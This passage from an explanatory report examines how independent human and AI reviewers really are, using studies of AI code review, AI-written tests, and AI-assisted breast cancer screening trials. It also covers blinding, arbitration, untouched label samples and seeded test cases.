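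Choosing models from different companies did not prevent correlated failures. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (ρ = 0.60). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. Whereas ρ measures whether models fail on the same items, this study measured how often two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong answer. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random guessing. An AI reviewer that shares the writer's wrong answer is likely to approve it, and models used as judges in that study overrated models weaker than themselves for this reason.

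*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) tested code review, unlike the two earlier studies. It ran five models on 150 code samples and concluded that they largely found the same bugs. On 19 samples, none of the models found anything. Combining Claude Haiku 4.5's findings with another model's lowered the F1 score, because the extra false alarms outweighed the few extra bugs found.

The effective number of votes applies to a panel that averages its opinions or takes a majority. Many teams instead hold a change back if any reviewer objects. For them, the relevant measure is how often every reviewer misses the same defect.

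### Wrong patches that look right

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate this. Two of the three researchers work for a company that makes a tool with an AI review step. The team collected 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests. After using stronger tests and rechecking the labels, the team classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct.

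Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work the model does before it answers. They could read the code, run it and write their own tests, but had no access to the messages of the agent that wrote the patch, so its explanations could not influence them.

| | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
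|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 of 55 | 25 of 55 | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 of 55 | 27 of 55 | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 of 55 | 28 of 55 | 4 of 35 |

Even the best setting let through 45 percent of the wrong patches, but it would still be useful. If about 17 percent of incoming patches were wrong, only about 9 percent of the patches it accepted would be wrong.

A second model from the same family added little. Opus at medium effort caught 29 of the wrong patches and Haiku at high effort caught 27, but 22 of these were the same. Together they caught 34 and missed 21. If their misses were independent, both would have missed only about 13 of the same patches. The correlation between their misses is 0.57, so the two reviewers are worth about 1.3 independent votes.

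Part of that correlation may come from the labels. For 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the failing test checks something that the original bug report may not have required. If both models rightly accepted such a patch, the calculation counts this as a shared error. But another copy of Opus 5.5 made the judgement about those 32 patches, so it isn't independent evidence either.

Of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong. The reviewer may have decided that the defect was outside the request, which was sometimes reasonable. Adding a reviewer who is better at finding defects would not change such decisions, though a clearer request might.

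Models can also share knowledge of the answer. Django's code is public, and Opus, given only the bug reports, could reproduce 67 percent of the lines in the official fixes that didn't appear in the reports. When its reasoning seemed to draw on a remembered fix, it accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches, compared with 54 of 117 otherwise. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may have compared the patch with the fix it remembered and accepted it because the two were similar, though those cases might also just have been harder.

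### A different reviewer or a stronger one?

Having a different model review the code might help because the new model makes different mistakes, or only because it makes fewer. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write solutions to 116 programming problems, then had each model review both sets. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code, and had to return a final program. The researchers used hidden tests to check whether that program was correct.

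| Writer | Correct without review | After review by Claude | After review by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 106 | 106 (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 96 (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| Codex | 83 | 104 (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 98 (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Claude's review of Codex's drafts raised the number of correct programs by 21. Codex's review of its own drafts raised it by 15, so changing the reviewer added only 6. Claude also solved 106 problems without a draft from Codex, two more than the pair solved, at about half the cost. This suggests that Claude helped by being the better programmer rather than by being a different model.

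The opposite pairing supports this reading. The two models were just as different when Codex reviewed Claude's programs, but its reviews reduced the number of correct programs by 10. In one case, Codex replaced a working method with one that failed. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they always required the reviewer to submit a program and never asked it simply to approve or reject the draft. Not every fix involved finding a bug. In one, Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the testing software from reading Codex's answer.

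Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the pairing from the difference in ability. A better test would give every arrangement two reviews, comparing a mixed pair with each model reviewing twice on its own. If the mixed pair beats both, at least part of the gain must come from the models making different mistakes.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, came closest to testing this. The study planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review plus one by a different model found 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the gain could still be due to greater ability rather than to combining different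 models.

Song also measured overlap, the number of errors both reviews found divided by the number that at least one found. It was 52 percent for two reviews by the same model and between 37 and 46 percent for reviews by different models. This suggests that changing the model makes reviews only a little more independent. A weaker outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no better than the original model reviewing its own work. The same-model results are less certain than the others because Song had only summaries written by the AI system running the experiment, not the raw output.

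There is better evidence that a stronger reviewer helps than that a different one does. If a team already writes its code with the strongest available model, it has no stronger model to review that code, and these experiments give little reason to expect much from a weaker one.

### When tests count as separate evidence

Running a program provides a different kind of evidence from reading it. A test feeds the program an input and compares the result with an expected answer. Persuasive descriptions and reviewer fatigue can't affect that comparison. If the shop had supplied its own test to check that an order of exactly £50 ships free, the agent's code would have failed.

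When the agent also supplies a test's expected answer, though, the test checks only whether the code does what the agent thought it should do. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how this affects fault detection. They asked five models, mostly smaller ones such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to solve programming tasks from three benchmarks. From the faulty solutions, they selected those whose faults were hardest to expose. Tests that the models wrote after the faulty code detected about 14 percent of the faults, while tests written before any code detected 25 percent.

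Writing the tests first works like independent verification, because the model can't see the code when it decides what the right answer is. But the model can still bring the same misunderstanding to both tasks. An agent that reads "£50 or more" as "more than £50" when it writes the tests may do so again when it writes the code. The low figure of 25 percent may partly reflect this, although the researchers deliberately chose faults that are hard to catch.

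Better instructions help only to a limited extent. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that models' tests caught at most about 30 percent of faults in AI-written code, even when the models received a description of the intended behaviour and inputs known to trigger the faults. Since the inputs were already right, the missed faults must be largely due to what the tests expected or checked.

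AI-written tests can still add useful evidence. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), they detected 69 percent of 29 real bugs from the history of Python projects, while human-written tests detected 17 percent. The comparison favours the AI because its tests were meant for use when someone fixes a bug, while the human tests were general. The code also came from existing projects, so the model wasn't checking its own interpretation of a request.

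The same logic applies to formal checks. A type checker can prove that a program never treats a word as a number, and a proof checker can confirm that a program meets a written specification for every possible input, which no set of tests can do. Because the checker verifies each step, the proof is reliable even if an AI wrote it. However, the checker does not verify that the specification itself is right. If the agent wrongly specifies that delivery is free only above £50, it can prove that its code is correct, and the customer with a £50 order will still pay for delivery.

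*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for using specifications, rather than another AI's opinion, as the separate check. In its small experiments, AI reviewers examined five Python functions, each with one planted bug, and caught between 0 and 100 percent of the bugs, depending on how specialised the subject was and which model did the reviewing. Claude reviewed a function that estimates interest rates between known values five times. Each time, it criticised an assumption that the data were sorted, missed that the calculation method was wrong and declared the code correct. Someone who knew which method the business required could have written one example that exposed the bug.

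Human-written tests are also incomplete. All 55 wrong Django patches had passed tests people had screened for fairness. The stronger tests that caught most of them came from the official fixes, so they sometimes required details nobody had asked for. A test is separate evidence about a change only if its expected answer comes from the request, an agreed standard or someone who hasn't relied on the agent's code. Even then, it covers only the cases its author thought to include.

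## Who reads first, and what each reader sees

When two readers judge the same item, their independence depends mostly on the order they work in and what each can see. Most review pipelines that combine people and AI use one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Steps | Dependence it removes | Dependence that remains | Human reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, marks visible | The AI marks the item, and a person decides with the marks in view | None | The marks can sway the person | One read, sometimes a shorter one |
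| Human first, then AI | A person records an answer, sees the AI's answer and may revise | The marks can't affect the recorded answer | The marks can affect the final answer | One full read and a second look |
| Both blind, with arbitration | A person and the AI judge separately, and another person settles disagreements | Neither can copy the other | The arbiter usually sees both answers | One full read, plus arbitration |
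| AI sorts the items | The AI's score decides whether one or two people read the item | None between AI and person, but two human readers can be blind to each other | Items the AI underrates get fewer human checks | Between one and two reads |
| People set the criteria | People write down what counts, and the AI applies it to every item | People don't react to an AI's verdict when they decide what matters | One misreading by the AI can affect every item | Time to write the criteria, then little per item |

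None of the five removes shared difficulty, such as a tumour hidden in dense tissue.

The first arrangement is usually the simplest to run, but it can waste much of a second check, as the British trial of computer-aided detection shows. In *The use of Computer Aided Detection tools in screening mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2005) counted 741 misses in the 2,994 decisions that readers made without the program on cases with cancer, or 24.7 percent. The program had correctly marked the cancer in 314 of those misses. Readers who kept every cancer they found alone and also accepted every correct mark would have missed 14.3 percent.

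Readers did better with the program's marks in 220 decisions about cancers and worse in 202, a net improvement of 18. A net improvement of 314 was never realistic, since the program also produced many false marks, but 18 was still a tiny gain.

### When the second person can't see the first answer

The effect of hiding one reader's answer from the next is easiest to measure between two people, because breast screening programmes have hidden answers this way on a large scale. In England two readers examine every woman's mammograms, and the software can hide the first reader's opinion by displaying only the word "Entered". Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, analysed the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. For about a third of the women, the second reader could not see the first reader's opinion.

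Among women attending for the first time, if the first reader wanted further tests, the second reader agreed 74.7 percent of the time when they could see that opinion and 69.8 percent when they couldn't. If the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second wanted further tests for about 2.3 percent of women, whether or not they could see the first reader's opinion. Seeing a colleague's suspicion added about 5 percentage points of agreement. The much larger gap between 69.8 and 2.3 percent can't come from copying, so most of the agreement comes from the images themselves.

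When a second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall a woman, the case skips arbitration. At these centres, disagreements went to a third reader or a group, who could decide that the woman didn't need more tests. With blind second readers, the centres recalled 3.96 percent of women instead of 4.16, and 22.1 percent of the recalled women had cancer instead of 20.6. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening found, was practically the same at 82.4 and 82.6 percent.

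Blinding may not explain all of those differences. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind, even though they had no earlier opinion to copy. Their recall rate differed by 0.26 percentage points between the two conditions, compared with 0.45 for second readers, so over half of the second readers' difference may come from the centres or their staff. However, Cooper and colleagues found a similar drop in recalls at the six centres that used both methods.

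They also cite a Dutch study with a different rule, under which a woman had further tests if either reader was worried. Blinding raised sensitivity in that study from 76 to 83 percent, and the rate of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screening rounds, was 1.5 per 1,000 women with blinding and 2.1 without. False alarms also rose, from 2.2 to 2.6 percent of women. Blinding thus seems mainly to prevent false alarms when an arbiter can dismiss a lone suspicion, and mainly to find more cancers when every suspicion leads to tests.

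Blind second reading takes a lot of work for each extra cancer it finds. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 Dutch examinations. The second reader added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first had found, or one for roughly every 1,200 extra reads, along with 530 false alarms. The first reader's results may not show what a single reader would achieve, because people may read differently when they know that nobody will check their work.

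Double checks of medicines can take the same two forms. A second nurse may work out the dose from the prescription before looking at the syringe, or may just nod when a colleague reads out the amount, and the chart carries two signatures in both cases.

### Replacing one of two blind readers with an AI

An AI can replace one of the two separate readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's results. If the AI's score passed a set limit, the case went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged it. All three readers judged the same women, so the researchers could compare different pairs of readers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025)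 reports that, in ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist plus the AI found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists and recalled 4 percent fewer women. The confidence interval for the increase in cancers found runs from 0 to 9 percent.

Other estimates come from simulations on old records. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. Google's AI detected 54.1 percent of the cancers that emerged over 39 months, compared with 43.7 percent for the first human reader. Replacing the second reader with the AI would have cut reading time by 32 percent and raised detection by 17.7 percent. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated a similar change in another population and found that the number of reads, including arbitration, fell by about half.

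These simulations must assume how an arbiter would have handled a suspicion that only the AI raised, because no doctor followed it up at the time. If arbiters distrust the AI, they may dismiss the cancers that only it detected, which are the reason for adding it. A blind AI also needs a well-chosen threshold, since no person checks its scores before they take effect. When the Google system ran at 12 British sites without influencing care, the distribution of its scores had changed enough that its threshold needed recalibrating.

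### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Many organisations want the person to benefit from the AI on every case, so they ask the person to answer first. Strigini and colleagues, who studied a program that marks mammograms, thought this order protected a reader's judgement better than showing the marks at once. The program's makers printed its marks on low-resolution copies, partly to discourage readers from treating them as a diagnosis. Software can enforce the order by hiding the AI's answer until the person has saved their own.

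Forensic laboratories have a similar procedure called *sequential unmasking*. A fingerprint examiner records the features of the print from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print, so the examiner can't look for features that match it. If the examiner later changes the record, the change remains visible. In *blind verification*, a second examiner compares the prints without knowing the first one's conclusion.

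*Who Goes First?* (2022) tested the human-first order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible abnormalities. Eleven saw the AI's estimates along with the image, while eight had to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the estimates and could then revise it.

| | AI shown at once | Human answers first |
|---|---|---|
| Findings flagged by the AI that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
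| Accuracy over all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy on clearer findings when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |
| Images on which the radiologist found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The clearer findings are those the study's lead radiologist expected colleagues to disagree on least. The provisional answer reduced reliance on the AI, mostly for findings that weren't critical to the animal's health. Of the critical findings that were flagged, the radiologists reported 67 percent in one group and 65 percent in the other.

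The radiologists rarely changed their minds after answering. They revised 70 of 10,560 judgements, and only 5 percent of those on which they had disagreed with the AI. Of the 70 revisions, 65 moved towards the AI. Keeping their first answers protected the radiologists from the AI's mistakes but also kept them from using its correct answers, and the AI alone was right 94 percent of the time. Based on the figures for clearer findings, showing the AI's answer at once gives better results whenever the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. That threshold is only a rough guide because there were so few radiologists.

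Doctors in a later trial were much more willing to revise. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 American doctors written cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 percent on average, and those who saw it after answering scored 82, though the difference could be due to chance. Doctors scored 75 percent without the AI, and the AI alone scored 87.

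In the human-first group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12. Yet doctors who had seen the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on this part of the test, which suggests that answering first made some people too slow to give up a wrong idea. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions.

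In this trial, the doctors' answers also influenced the AI. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently, but in the human-first group its prompt already contained the doctor's answers. The researchers checked 29 cases from each group. When the doctor answered first, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases. When the AI went first, its list contained all three of the diagnoses the doctor later gave in 3 percent. Hiding the doctor's answers from the AI works better than telling it to ignore them, and is easy to do because the pipeline can run the AI before adding the doctor's text.

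Answering first also doesn't always leave people further from the AI. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) compared five specialists who answered before seeing an AI's evidence with six doctors who worked alongside it. The specialists ended up agreeing with the AI more, while accuracy improved by similar amounts in both groups. Three of the six doctors were residents, so the groups differed in experience as well as in method. The specialists may also have matched the AI because both were right. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people will keep their first answer once they see the AI's evidence.

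PRAIM, the study of German breast screening by Eisemann and colleagues, is the largest test of a human-first step. Radiologists could choose to use software with a feature called the safety net. They read the mammograms without any marks on the images. If they called an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed an alert with the location of the suspicious area, and they had to accept or reject the alert.

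Among 260,739 women in the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, or 48 percent. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38 percent of these recalled women had cancer, compared with about 15 percent of all women recalled in the study. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, though the other radiologist might have caught some. Nobody yet knew how many of the rejected alerts were cancers.

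These radiologists changed their minds ten times as often as the veterinary ones, probably because they saw an alert only when the AI was confident and disagreed with them, and they had to respond to it. The veterinary radiologists received estimates for all 33 findings on every image, and about half of the AI's positive flags were wrong.

A selective alert also takes little time. Examinations with the safety net took a median of 99 seconds, compared with 30 for those on which the AI gave no verdict. If each alert added a minute, finding the 204 cancers took about 37 extra hours, or 11 minutes each. By contrast, if the extra reads in the Dutch study took 50 seconds each, roughly the German average, the second reader spent about 17 hours on each additional cancer. The comparison overstates the AI's advantage if the other German radiologist would have found many of the 204, but that probably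 would not close so large a gap.

### When an AI decides how many people look

Screening programmes are short of radiologists, so the bigger attraction of AI is that it could let them drop some human reads. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard reading by two radiologists or to AI-supported screening. In the AI group, one radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate risk scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious findings on the images. About 90 percent of examinations went to a single radiologist, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the total number of reads fell by 44 percent.

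This looks like a bad design for anyone who wants independent checks. If the AI underrates a visible tumour, the same mistake sends the examination to one radiologist instead of two and may also leave the tumour unmarked.

An interim analysis of 80,033 women, which Sánchez summarises, nevertheless found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, with the same false-positive rate of 1.5 percent. Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer women come to harm, because some small tumours would never have caused illness and others would have been found in time at the next round. The more useful test is what happens to the women the pipeline cleared.

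Interval cancers provide that test, and they tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. They are an independent check on the pipeline because they are diagnosed later and from other evidence, typically after a woman notices a symptom. If the AI missed a tumour and the radiologist agreed with it, the tumour can still grow and be counted. Some interval cancers were invisible or absent at screening, but random assignment should spread those evenly between the two groups.

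Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported the final count after two years.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (healthy women correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

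The trial was designed to show that the interval cancer rate with AI was no more than 20 percent higher than without it. The confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers with AI to 18 percent more, so the trial narrowly met that goal but didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant. But sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers don't fall. The table's figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, while interval cancers fell by only 11. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but nobody can yet say how many needed treatment.

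In PRAIM, after statistical adjustment, radiologists in the AI group found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 in the control group, with slightly fewer recalls. Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the extra 1.0 per 1,000. These are abnormal cells that haven't spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. The 2025 results came too early to include interval cancers. PRAIM wasn't randomised, so radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI software, and some used it mainly for examinations the AI had already tagged as normal. The researchers corrected for this with a method they had tested in simulations, but such a correction protects less well against bias than random assignment.

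The "normal" tags are the less independent half of the PRAIM design, because radiologists saw them before reading. They spent an average of 39 seconds on tagged examinations and 67 seconds on the others. In the AI group, they found 20 cancers among 154,891 tagged examinations, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the control group, the AI rated 107,164 examinations as normal, but radiologists did not see these ratings. They found 25 cancers among those examinations, or 2.3 per 10,000.

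We would expect this if the tag made people less careful. But the numbers are small, and radiologists in the AI group recalled slightly more of these women for tests, which doesn't suggest they had stopped looking. Some radiologists in the control group had also seen the tag in their worklist before choosing the other software. The follow-up on interval cancers should be a much better guide, because it will include cancers in tagged examinations that every reader passed as normal.

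It will also help to settle whether anyone needs to read these examinations at all. At 39 seconds each, a radiologist would spend about 84 hours reading tagged examinations for every cancer found. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if radiologists had skipped them, cancer detection in the AI group would still have been 16.7 percent higher than in the control group, with 56.7 percent fewer examinations to read. A programme could use some of the time saved for a blind second read of the difficult examinations.

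Denmark's national programme had similar results. After it adopted AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, false positives fell from 2.39 to 1.63 percent, and radiologists' workload fell by a third. These figures come from different periods, so other changes in the programme may have contributed.

### Writing the criteria before reading the verdicts

Two blind readers grading open-ended work, such as an AI's written answers, may disagree because they care about different things. In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz (2026) proposes that people decide what a good answer must contain and an AI checks which answers contain it. An expert marks each requirement, called a *nugget*, as essential, desirable or something to avoid.

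In Dietz's example, an expert assesses answers about the growing demand for avocados. The expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico and writes a short note. The AI turns the note into a question that can be checked against any answer: how has demand contributed to crime and law-enforcement problems in Mexico? The expert can edit the wording, then see which answers the AI has matched to the question. The AI is not allowed to propose questions of its own.

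This removes one kind of anchoring, because the expert never has to accept or reject an AI's verdict before forming an opinion. It also changes the expert's workload. To compare 20 systems on 50 questions, an expert would normally have to grade 1,000 answers. With this method, the expert writes 50 lists, and adding another system requires no new lists.

AI can still influence the requirements in two ways. Experts find it hard to list requirements from nothing, so they first read some of the systems' answers, in random order and with the names hidden. If every system omits an important fact, the expert may not think of it either. The preview also lets an expert reword a requirement until the AI matches it as intended. This is useful when the wording was vague, but it could shift the requirement towards whatever the AI can recognise. A matching error repeats across every answer, so someone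 still needs to check a sample of the matches by hand. Dietz describes a prototype and doesn't test whether its scores are more accurate than those from the other arrangements.

The method suits tasks where experts can put what matters into words, as they may be able to with a content policy or a program's requirements. But a radiologist would struggle to write down what makes a faint shadow suspicious, and if the criteria are incomplete, an AI that applies them consistently will repeat the same mistakes.

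### When visible marks are worth the lost independence

MASAI is strong evidence against insisting on independence. It compared standard reading by two radiologists with a pipeline in which the AI's marks were visible and usually only one radiologist read. The AI pipeline did no worse on a measure that neither the AI nor the radiologists could influence. A hospital that refused on principle to show the marks might miss cancers that the AI would have helped it find, and it would need more radiologists.

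The trial doesn't show that visible marks are better than hidden ones, because it had no group in which one radiologist and the AI read separately and an arbiter settled disagreements. ScreenTrustCAD tested something close to that, also with good results. Both designs may be better than ordinary double reading because the AI is a good reader, whether or not radiologists see its marks.

Outside screening, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

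The average hides a sharp split. When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. They illustrate this with three tasks from one earlier study, including these two:

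| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | At least one right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |

The last column, calculated from the first two, shows the best anyone could do by always choosing the right answer of the two. People came close to that limit with birds, but with hotel reviews they would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

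The doctors who used GPT-4 and the veterinary radiologists also scored a little below the AI alone. As AI improves, more pipelines will fall into this group, and a reviewer who sees the AI's answer and occasionally overrules it may lower the average accuracy. An organisation may still need a reviewer to take legal responsibility, or to catch rare failures that hardly affect the average. But a reviewer who hasn't seen the AI's answer is more useful for catching failures.

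Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation. They found only three experiments that divided a task in advance between the AI and a person. The average result of those three was slightly positive, but compatible with either a gain or a loss. Results varied enormously between experiments, so the averages poorly predict how any particular pipeline will perform.

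The more practical comparison is between visible marks and blind reading with arbitration, and the result depends heavily on the arbiter. Suppose that each item has only two possible answers, so two wrong readers always agree. Suppose also that an AI is right on 90 percent of items, a person working alone is right on 85 percent, and their errors are independent. Both are then right on 76.5 percent of items, both are wrong on 1.5 percent, and they disagree on 22 percent. An arbiter who settles 80 percent of the disagreements correctly brings the total correct to 94.1 percent.

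Now suppose the person sees the AI's marks instead, and is right on 97 percent of items when the AI is right but only 50 percent when it is wrong. Overall accuracy is then 92.3 percent. Blind reading is 1.8 points more accurate but requires 22 arbitrations for every 100 items, or about 12 for each error it prevents. If the arbiter is right on fewer than 72 percent of disagreements, showing the marks is more accurate, even before counting the work of arbitration. Where the person and the AI tend to fail on the same items, they disagree less often and blinding helps less.

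Visible marks are therefore a reasonable choice when the AI is usually right, its readers can recognise many of its errors, and good arbiters are scarce. Breast screening meets these conditions fairly well, and interval cancers would eventually reveal if radiologists were copying the AI's misses. A moderation team has more reason to use some blind reads, because it has no similar way to discover hateful posts that everyone overlooked.

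A hospital that only wants to find more cancers can accept some copying, but one that also wants to measure the AI's error rate can't. A hospital can do both if the software records the radiologist's first answer before showing any of the AI's results, as the German safety net does in part.

The company behind the PRAIM software updated its AI models three times during the study without using data from the study. It had trained them on biopsy results as well as radiologists' reports, and had used later screening rounds to confirm the images labelled normal. A radiologist in PRAIM who trusted a wrong "normal" tag could therefore harm a patient, but the mistake couldn't enter the next version's training data. Developers will lose that protection if they train on reports from AI-supported reading without reserving labels from other sources.

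## Keeping some labels free of AI influence

An *untouched sample* is a set of items that people label without seeing any AI output, and that the organisation sets aside for measuring or training. A laboratory with such a sample can compare the AI's diagnoses with judgements the AI did not influence, and check whether its pathologists label slides differently when the AI is switched on.

The laboratory has to choose the slides at random from its ordinary work because, as in content moderation, a sample of only the items the AI flagged wouldn't show what the AI missed.

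### How many untouched labels are enough?

Suppose an AI misdiagnoses about 3 percent of slides, and the laboratory wants to know the rate to within 1 percentage point. The usual formula for a 95 percent confidence interval is:

n = p × (1 − p) × (1.96 / margin)²

Here p is the expected error rate, so n = 0.03 × 0.97 × (1.96 / 0.01)², or about 1,118 slides. Other goals need many more:

| Goal | Slides to label blind |
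|---|---|
| Estimate a 3% error rate to within 1 point | 1,118 |
| Estimate it to within half a point | 4,472 |
| Estimate a 3% miss rate for cancers to within 1 point, if one slide in ten has cancer | About 11,200 |
| Have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% to 4% between two periods | About 5,300 in each period |

A quick check of 200 slides would find about six errors, which is consistent with a true error rate from 1.1 to 6.4 percent.

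These figures assume that the blind labels are correct. If each slide has two possible diagnoses, and a pathologist working alone is wrong on 5 percent of slides, independently of the AI, then an AI that is wrong on 3 percent will disagree with the pathologist on 7.7 percent. A laboratory that counted every disagreement as an AI error would estimate the AI's error rate at more than twice its true value. Using the majority diagnosis of three blind pathologists would reduce disagreement with the AI to 3.7 percent if they err independently, but it would triple the number of readings.

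The expert should see a random selection of the slides on which the AI and the pathologist agreed, as well as those on which they disagreed. Sending only the disagreements would save work, but the expert would never see a slide that both got wrong. If the AI gets 3 percent of slides wrong and the pathologist also gets a third of those wrong, the laboratory will measure an AI error rate of only 2 percent.

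A smaller sample can be enough for a rougher question, such as whether an AI could replace one human annotator. Omar and colleagues designed a test for this that often needed only about 100 items. It takes at least three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI's label, and checks whether disagreement within the group grows by more than about 10 percent. With a standard prompt, AI models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. But the test measures agreement rather than correctness, so an AI could also pass because the annotators had copied it.

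### How an untouched sample stops being untouched

Developers can spoil a sample by training on it or by testing on it too often. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model on the same 1,118 slides, and each version has a true error rate of 3 percent. If their errors are independent, the luckiest version will have a measured error rate of about 2 percent. The company may choose that version and announce an improvement that doesn't exist.

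The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends several defences against this in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. The agency prefers new test cases, but a company that reuses old ones should draw them at random from a larger, growing collection, limit how often it uses each case, and retire cases from outdated equipment. Developers should see only summary results, and a log should record everyone who opens the data.

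Those controls don't stop annotators from asking an AI for help on their own. If they copy a fifth of their supposedly blind labels from the AI under test, and the rest are correct, a true error rate of 3 percent will appear to be 2.4 percent. Copying from a different AI would hide fewer errors if that AI made different mistakes. Supervisors can have people label the sample on computers without access to AI tools. They can also look for annotators who repeat an unusual wrong answer that a popular chatbot gives, although a misleading item could lead a person to the same answer without help.

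Blind labels could also come from the first answers people record, before the AI's marks appear. This takes little extra work, but FDA warns that readers in such studies may report too little on the first read because they know a second is coming. Their blind labels would then be worse than their normal unaided work, and the AI would look more helpful than it is. Collecting the labels in a separate session with no AI read afterwards avoids this problem.

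People's unaided standards may also shift after years of working with an AI. To detect this, a hospital could save some cases that its staff labelled before the AI arrived and have current staff read them blind. Changes in staff or medical practice could also make the new labels differ from the old ones, but without the old labels the hospital might not notice any difference.

### Planting cases with known answers

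*Seeded cases* are items with settled answers that an organisation slips into ordinary work. They help test the reviewer, whereas an untouched sample mainly tests the AI. A hospital can take an old scan with a confirmed tumour, remove the AI's mark, and see whether the radiologist still finds the tumour. When Marzahl and colleagues planted errors in their experiment, experts left most of the false mitoses in place.

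The hospital shouldn't falsify marks on a current patient's scan. It can use old cases instead, provided the software keeps the results out of real medical records.

If reviewers catch about half of the planted errors, 96 planted errors are enough to estimate the catch rate to within 10 percentage points. A whole team can manage that many, but one person would take a long time. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day, one of them with a planted error, would need 96 working days, or nearly five months.

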